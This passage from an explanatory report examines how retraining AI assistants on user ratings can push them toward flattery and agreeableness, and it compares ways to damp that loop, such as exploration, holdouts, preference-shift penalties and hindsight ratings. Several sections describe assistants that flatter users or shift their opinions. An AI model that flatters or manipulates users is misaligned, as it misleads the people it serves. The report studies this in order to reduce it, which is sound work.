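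YouTube's recommender chooses among videos that other people made, and in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study its choices were more moderate than those of the most partisan viewers. An assistant writes its own answers, so the supply of content made by others doesn't limit what it can offer a user who wants something more extreme. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a growing catalogue prevents runaway interest. An assistant can always produce new answers, but if they all flatter the user in different words, its catalogue is effectively small.

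People also mostly come to an assistant with a question, while a video site can play the next clip without being asked. Users' work, studies and daily problems keep supplying topics that the assistant didn't choose, so the range of topics is less likely to narrow than the style of the answers, which users see whatever they ask about.

Explicit ratings let users give feedback strategically, but users have less reason to do so when they all share the same model weights. If an assistant has no stored memories, one person's thumbs-down will hardly change the next answer that person gets. Participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment who expected no personal recommendations were in much the same position. They believed the researchers were learning what the general population likes, and they gave fewer ratings than participants who expected recommendations. But the researchers found no sign that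 telling participants which signals mattered had less effect on this group than on those who expected recommendations. A company that announces it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore get more ratings, and from different people, even if nobody's opinion of the assistant has changed.

The small effects on political opinion are the least safe findings to apply to AI assistants. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study watched videos that couldn't answer their objections, whereas an assistant can respond to each one. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial moved opinions much further, although most of that shift later faded. In the experiment on X, going back to the earlier feed didn't bring back the earlier opinions. Similarly, when a company withdraws a version of its assistant, as OpenAI did in April 2025, users may keep some of the habits and expectations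 they picked up from it, even though the old model returns at once.

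## Which measures damp the loop, and what do they cost?

Companies have several ways to damp the loop, though most of the evidence on them comes from recommender systems and simulations.

### Showing answers the model wouldn't choose

*Exploration* means deliberately giving some users responses the current model would not pick, to collect feedback the company would otherwise never get. Those users may get worse responses now, but the company hopes later versions will serve everyone better.

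Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the downside and the benefit separately on Facebook Watch, a video service. They reserved about 6% of what some users saw for videos by creators those users had never interacted with. They chose the creators by Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess at each creator's appeal from the range the evidence allows and picks the creator with the highest guess. Little-known creators have a wide range, so they get a chance to be shown. If a user keeps ignoring a creator, the system soon stops showing that creator to them.

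The researchers also trained two models on equal amounts of data, but only one model learned from reactions to the exploratory videos. They compared four groups of users over four weeks. A "strong connection" means a user engaged repeatedly with the same creator.

| Exploratory videos shown? | Model trained on reactions to them? | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Baseline | Baseline |
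| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

The third row is encouraging for assistants, because people who never saw an exploratory video gained from other people's reactions. If that gain stayed at 0.28% no matter how few people explored, exploration would raise total engagement as long as fewer than about 53% of users took part. But the gain would presumably shrink as the amount of exploratory data fell.

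Ordinary A/B tests can miss much of the benefit of exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a short-video platform with billions of users. Both groups in such a test share one catalogue, so when exploration helps a new video find an audience in one group, the other group benefits too. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, for example pairing 5% of users with 5% of the videos. One group's feed had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it lost this help and competed like any other. Over the next three months, about 50% more videos in this group than in the other received 10,000 further positive reactions. The increase was similar for videos that reached a million or ten million.

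That result shows that videos benefit, but not whether viewers do. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated from a model of survey answers, fell and kept falling. The argument that exploration helps viewers by enlarging the catalogue therefore depends on combining the two experiments. A more direct six-week test, using a different exploration method, found a steady rise in satisfied daily users.

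An assistant's developer would face the same leak if it trained one new version on feedback from both groups. To avoid this, it would have to train a separate version on each group's feedback, much as Mahajan and colleagues did.

Exploration can also fail because another part of the system filters out the new material. In a live test of over 30 days, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) used a language model to suggest new interests to viewers of a video platform. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. But videos found through the new interests appeared 41% less often than those found through people's existing interests, even though viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The ranking model probably scored unfamiliar material too low, although some of the 13.6% may reflect that it let through only the most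 promising videos. A reward model could cause the same problem in an assistant if it gives an unusual but good answer a low score, because training then makes that answer rare before any user can rate it.

Feedback on assistants is also scarce. Meta AI gets about one heart per thousand replies, and at that rate 100,000 exploratory replies would get about 100 hearts. Side-by-side choices provide more evidence per reply and do less harm, since the user also gets the usual answer. Even so, a company could hardly justify showing someone an answer about drug doses that it believed was worse.

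Exploration guarantees one condition of Hardt's proof, that every answer still appears sometimes. It doesn't reduce the feedback strength or correct a rating bias, so if people reward flattery, more exploration will find flattery that they rate even higher.

### Keeping some users on an unchanged model

A company can also leave a random group of users, called a *holdout*, on an old version while everyone else gets updates. Suppose both groups start out preferring a validating answer to a correcting one 50% of the time. Six months later, the figure is 56% among updated users and 52% in the holdout. The updates account for four points of the six-point rise among updated users. The other two come from the outside world or from continued use of the old version.

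The holdout's ratings can also steady the training itself. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that come partly from the model's influence and partly from elsewhere:

data in round t = (1 − q)·D(θ) + q·P(t)

D(θ) is the distribution map from before, P(t) is data that the deployed model doesn't affect, and q is the share of such data. (Lee and Zrnic write α for q.) P(t) can change from round to round, for instance with exam season. They prove that each round of retraining brings the model closer to that round's stable model if

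ε < γ / ((1 − q)L)

This is the limit from the central theorem divided by 1 − q. If half the data come from elsewhere, users' reactions can be twice as strong.

When P(t) changes, the stable model moves too, so retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a constant times the sum of two distances: how far the first model was from the first stable model, and how far the stable model moves over all rounds. Retraining therefore works well when P(t) changes slowly, but may do badly when it keeps changing sharply.

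Developers could deliberately supply the P(t) part with a holdout. For example, the agreeable assistant with ε = 1.2 diverges under plain retraining. Developers could keep the holdout users on a neutral version so that their average taste stays at 1.

| Training data from the holdout | Retraining rule | Agreeableness settles at | Average taste of updated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 + 1.2θ | Never settles | – |
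| 25% | 1 + 0.9θ | 10 | 13 |
| 50% | 1 + 0.6θ | 2.5 | 4 |

The company could keep a small holdout on the old version instead of half its users, if it gave the holdout's ratings extra weight and accepted more noise. The drawback is that updated users want more agreement than they get, as the last column shows. Many people would call that a benefit here, but they might not if θ stood for how much detail the assistant gives.

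A loop that only just converges also magnifies outside changes. In the 25% row, if the holdout's average taste rises by 0.2, the end point rises by 0.5. In Lee and Zrnic's simulation of credit scoring, a larger share of outside data lowered the extra loss when those data stayed the same, but raised it when those data changed randomly each round.

Holdouts don't stay isolated for long. Their members read emails that newer assistants wrote, and some use a rival product. Others leave because they want new features, so those who remain may be unusually fond of the old version. People who had used earlier versions also bring old habits, as in the experiment on X's feed. New users therefore make a cleaner holdout. A company also can't keep anyone on a version that turns out to be dangerous.

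### Using two versions to find the model's effect

Lee and Zrnic also analyse a way of using the comparison to update the model. The company nudges the model slightly in a random direction for half its users and in the opposite direction for the other half. Outside events affect both halves alike, so the difference in loss between them shows which way to move the model. If performative risk is convex, these updates follow the optimal model as it changes, though how far they fall short again depends on how far it moves.

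The danger is that the company can use this method to measure the model's influence on users accurately and then exploit it. In the earlier agreeableness example with ε = 0.25, the company would start at the stable level of 1.33 and try 1.43 and 1.23. Once users had adapted, the more agreeable version would earn an average rating 0.07 higher, so the company would keep raising agreeableness until it reached 2.

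Another drawback is that the method's guaranteed loss grows with the number of parameters. This makes the method unworkable for billions of weights, but it might work for a few settings, such as length and warmth.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when incoming data change, whatever the reason. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector for changes caused by the model's own predictions. It divides cases into bands, gives alternate bands opposite predictions regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If favourable predictions attract more cases of the same kind, the number of cases in a band should rise and fall with the swaps. Changes with other causes should not follow that schedule.

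An assistant's developer could alternate styles in a similar way. For a month, the assistant could answer cooking questions at length and travel questions briefly. The developer could then swap the styles and check whether the number of questions on each topic changed with answer length.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer intervals between swaps made it more reliable, and sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. When predictions had no influence, the detector still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The detector found all but the weakest feedback in two, but failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions with only 0.17% in the rarer class.

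The test requires some deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable in medicine or lending. It also has to run before the data stabilizes. When an ordinary model handled part of the stream and pushed the data to a stable state, detection became much less reliable because the data had stopped changing. A company whose users and assistant had already settled into a narrow state would therefore have trouble detecting the loop that caused it.

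### Penalising changes in preference

Instead of just measuring how a model changes people, a company can train it to change them less. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a way to do this before releasing a recommender. They train a model of users on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. This user model estimates people's preferences and predicts how further recommendations would change them. The new recommender then practises on simulated users, and its reward is the sum of three scores for the items they choose:

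value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by baseline preferences

The baseline is what the person would have come to prefer if a recommender had picked items at random, a proxy for having no recommender. Because the baseline can change, this term allows for tastes that would have changed anyway. The three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences |
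|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty cut engagement (first column) by 30% for a recommender that plans ahead. The second row, where the penalty cut engagement by only 8%, is probably the fairer comparison because plain retraining involves no planning to change users.

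These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. The penalised recommender did almost as well when trained on the learned user model instead. But for the recommender in the first row, the learned model estimated the value by baseline preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users, in a simulation they designed to reward changing users' tastes. The method also needs a rule for how preferences produce choices, though a moderately wrong rule did little harm in the tests. With real people, a company could check the predicted choices but not the preferences behind them.

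In the agreeableness example with ε = 0.25, the penalty lowers the best level, as intended. If the company gives equal weight to ratings by users' original taste of 1, the best level falls from 2 to 1.33, which happens to be the stable level. If the baseline taste is also 1 and the company adds it as a third term, the best level falls to 1.2.

If θ is instead the rigour of a maths tutor, then by the same arithmetic the penalty lowers the best level of rigour from 2 to 1.2 and removes much of the tutor's incentive to make students like rigour more. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will apply to some harmless or welcome changes, because they define only a few kinds of change as safe and treat all others as suspect.

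For an assistant, even the baseline is hard to define. Nobody would keep using an assistant that gave random answers long enough to show how preferences develop without influence. The baseline might be a group of users kept on an old version, but then the penalty would not cover that version's own effects on people. People who use no assistant would avoid this problem, but they differ from users in other ways, and the company has no record of their choices.

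### Asking again once the consequences are known

A rating given right after an answer partly reflects what the person expects to happen next, and the answer can change that expectation. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may rate the answer highly, then be disappointed when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore trained chatbots on ratings given with hindsight.

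Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some would harm people, so the researchers simulated them. A language model played a shopper who talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, found out whether the product met their needs, and only then judged the conversation. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so false claims couldn't improve it.

Two hundred people then used one of two versions of a small Llama model in ten shopping scenarios. Everyone gave one rating after the conversation and another once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

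| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. The study is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters when a product either meets a stated need or doesn't. It is weaker evidence about advice on a novel or a marriage, where a simulation has no table of correct answers. People who bought nothing also got no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not be marked down for it.

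Second thoughts seem to have smaller effects in ordinary use. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had people rate a language model's answers immediately and again about 44 hours later. Trust was the only rated quality that changed significantly, and most of the changes were decreases. The p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence when a study tests several qualities. Interviews gave a clearer reason to collect later ratings, because participants had changed their minds after running the code, following a recipe, or checking with other people.

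Enthusiasm can also fade without any bad outcome. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than a control group by 0.86 standard deviations, but two weeks later the difference was 0.32. A company that relied only on the first rating would overestimate how much its users value the chatbot.

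The user's next message is a faster source of hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that gives a model its own answer together with the user's follow-up, such as a complaint that they had asked for only yes or no. Training then discourages the words in the answer that become less likely under the model once the follow-up is included. This needs no extra effort from users, but it catches only the mistakes they notice and mention, so it will probably miss flattery they enjoy.

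Collecting real later ratings takes time. In 44 hours, Cursor could release eight or nine new versions, so the ratings would be for a model that had already been replaced. Many people would never answer the second request, and those who did might be the most pleased or the angriest. The assistant would also have had longer to influence them. Hindsight can correct people's false expectations, but if they have come to like flattery, their later ratings will reflect that. It would help to ask about facts, such as whether the code still runs, as well as about satisfaction.

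### Changing the pace of retraining

Theory gives no general rule for whether retraining less often damps the loop. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks that choose between moderate and strict standards for loans. Good applicants can pay to make their applications look even better, and bad ones can either improve or fake information. Faking is cheaper than improving, and moderate banks can't detect it. In each population, strategies that earn more become more common over time.

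The model has two stable end points. In the first, strict banks reject cheats, but good applicants have to pay to be accepted. In the second, moderate banks accept good applicants as they are, but accept cheats too. The speed of adaptation affects which end point the system reaches, but not where the end points are. In one setting, 30% of starting points led to the second outcome when banks and applicants adapted equally fast, and 52% did when banks adapted five times faster.

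A likely explanation follows from the equations. With the numbers used here and all bad applicants cheating, a bank earns more from a moderate standard than a strict one as long as over 44% of good applicants haven't yet paid to improve their applications. Fast banks relax their standards while this is still true, and the good applicants then have no reason to change. Slower banks give good applicants time to improve their applications, after which a strict standard earns more. By analogy, a company that retrained very quickly on thumbs-ups might adjust to early gaming of its ratings before other users had changed their behaviour.

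But Couto and colleagues note an opposite result from 2021, in which Zrnic and colleagues found that faster updates by a single decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides. They suggest the results may differ because their own model has many competing institutions. That model also has only a few fixed strategies, and nobody has tested it on people.

In the earlier example where users' taste for agreement builds on the previous round's taste, the loop converges only if ε is below one half. If the company waits for tastes to stop changing before each retraining, the multiplier becomes ε/(1 − ε), which is below 1 under the same condition, so waiting doesn't make a diverging loop of this kind converge. Waiting can also destabilize a stable loop. The warmth example settled because only half the users reacted each round, and waiting for everyone to react would bring back the widening swings.

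Slower retraining gives staff more time to find problems. If retraining were faster, a launch review like the one OpenAI tightened after April 2025 would have to be brief. But slower retraining also leaves known faults in place for longer, and a rarely updated model falls further behind when the outside world changes quickly.

### The measures side by side

The table also includes three measures from earlier sections: regularisation (the penalties on size or on distance from a fixed reference), reference data and foresighted optimisation. "Movement" means change from one version to the next.

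| Measure | What it assumes | Strongest evidence | Does it stop movement? | Does it improve the end point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Ratings reveal which unfamiliar answers are good | Tested on real users of video recommenders | No | Yes, if good answers were being overlooked |
| Training partly on a holdout | The holdout stays unaffected by new versions | Proved for mixed data; simulated | Yes, if the holdout has enough weight | Only if the holdout's tastes are a better guide |
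| Drift detection | Data respond to predictions before the next swap | Simulated | No, it only gives a warning | No |
| Penalty on preference shift | A trustworthy baseline and an accurate user model | Simulated | It limits changes in users | Yes, if the baseline is good; it also blocks welcome change |
| Later ratings | People learn the outcome and their tastes haven't shifted | Tested on 200 people, after training on simulated ratings | No | Yes, for errors that outcomes reveal |
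| Slower retraining | The company knows how fast users react | Simulated, with conflicting results | It slows movement but may not stop it | It can change which end point the loop reaches |
| Regularisation | Zero, or the reference, is a sensible place to stay near | Proved in simple models | Yes, if strong enough | Sometimes; it can also remove good end points |
| Reference data | The data are free of the assistant's influence | Proved; simulated with real image and text models | Yes, with a large enough share | It protects variety, but only of what the data contain |
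| Foresighted optimisation | Ratings reflect what is good for people, whose tastes stay fixed | Simulated, including with a small language model | Not in general | Yes, for reward model errors; it can speed up a drift in taste |

Some of these measures work better together. A holdout can provide the baseline for a preference penalty, and foresighted optimisation has a better target if it predicts the ratings users give once they know the consequences. Others conflict. A strong pull towards a reference policy makes unusual answers rare, which limits exploration, and later ratings are of little use to a company that replaces its model every few hours.
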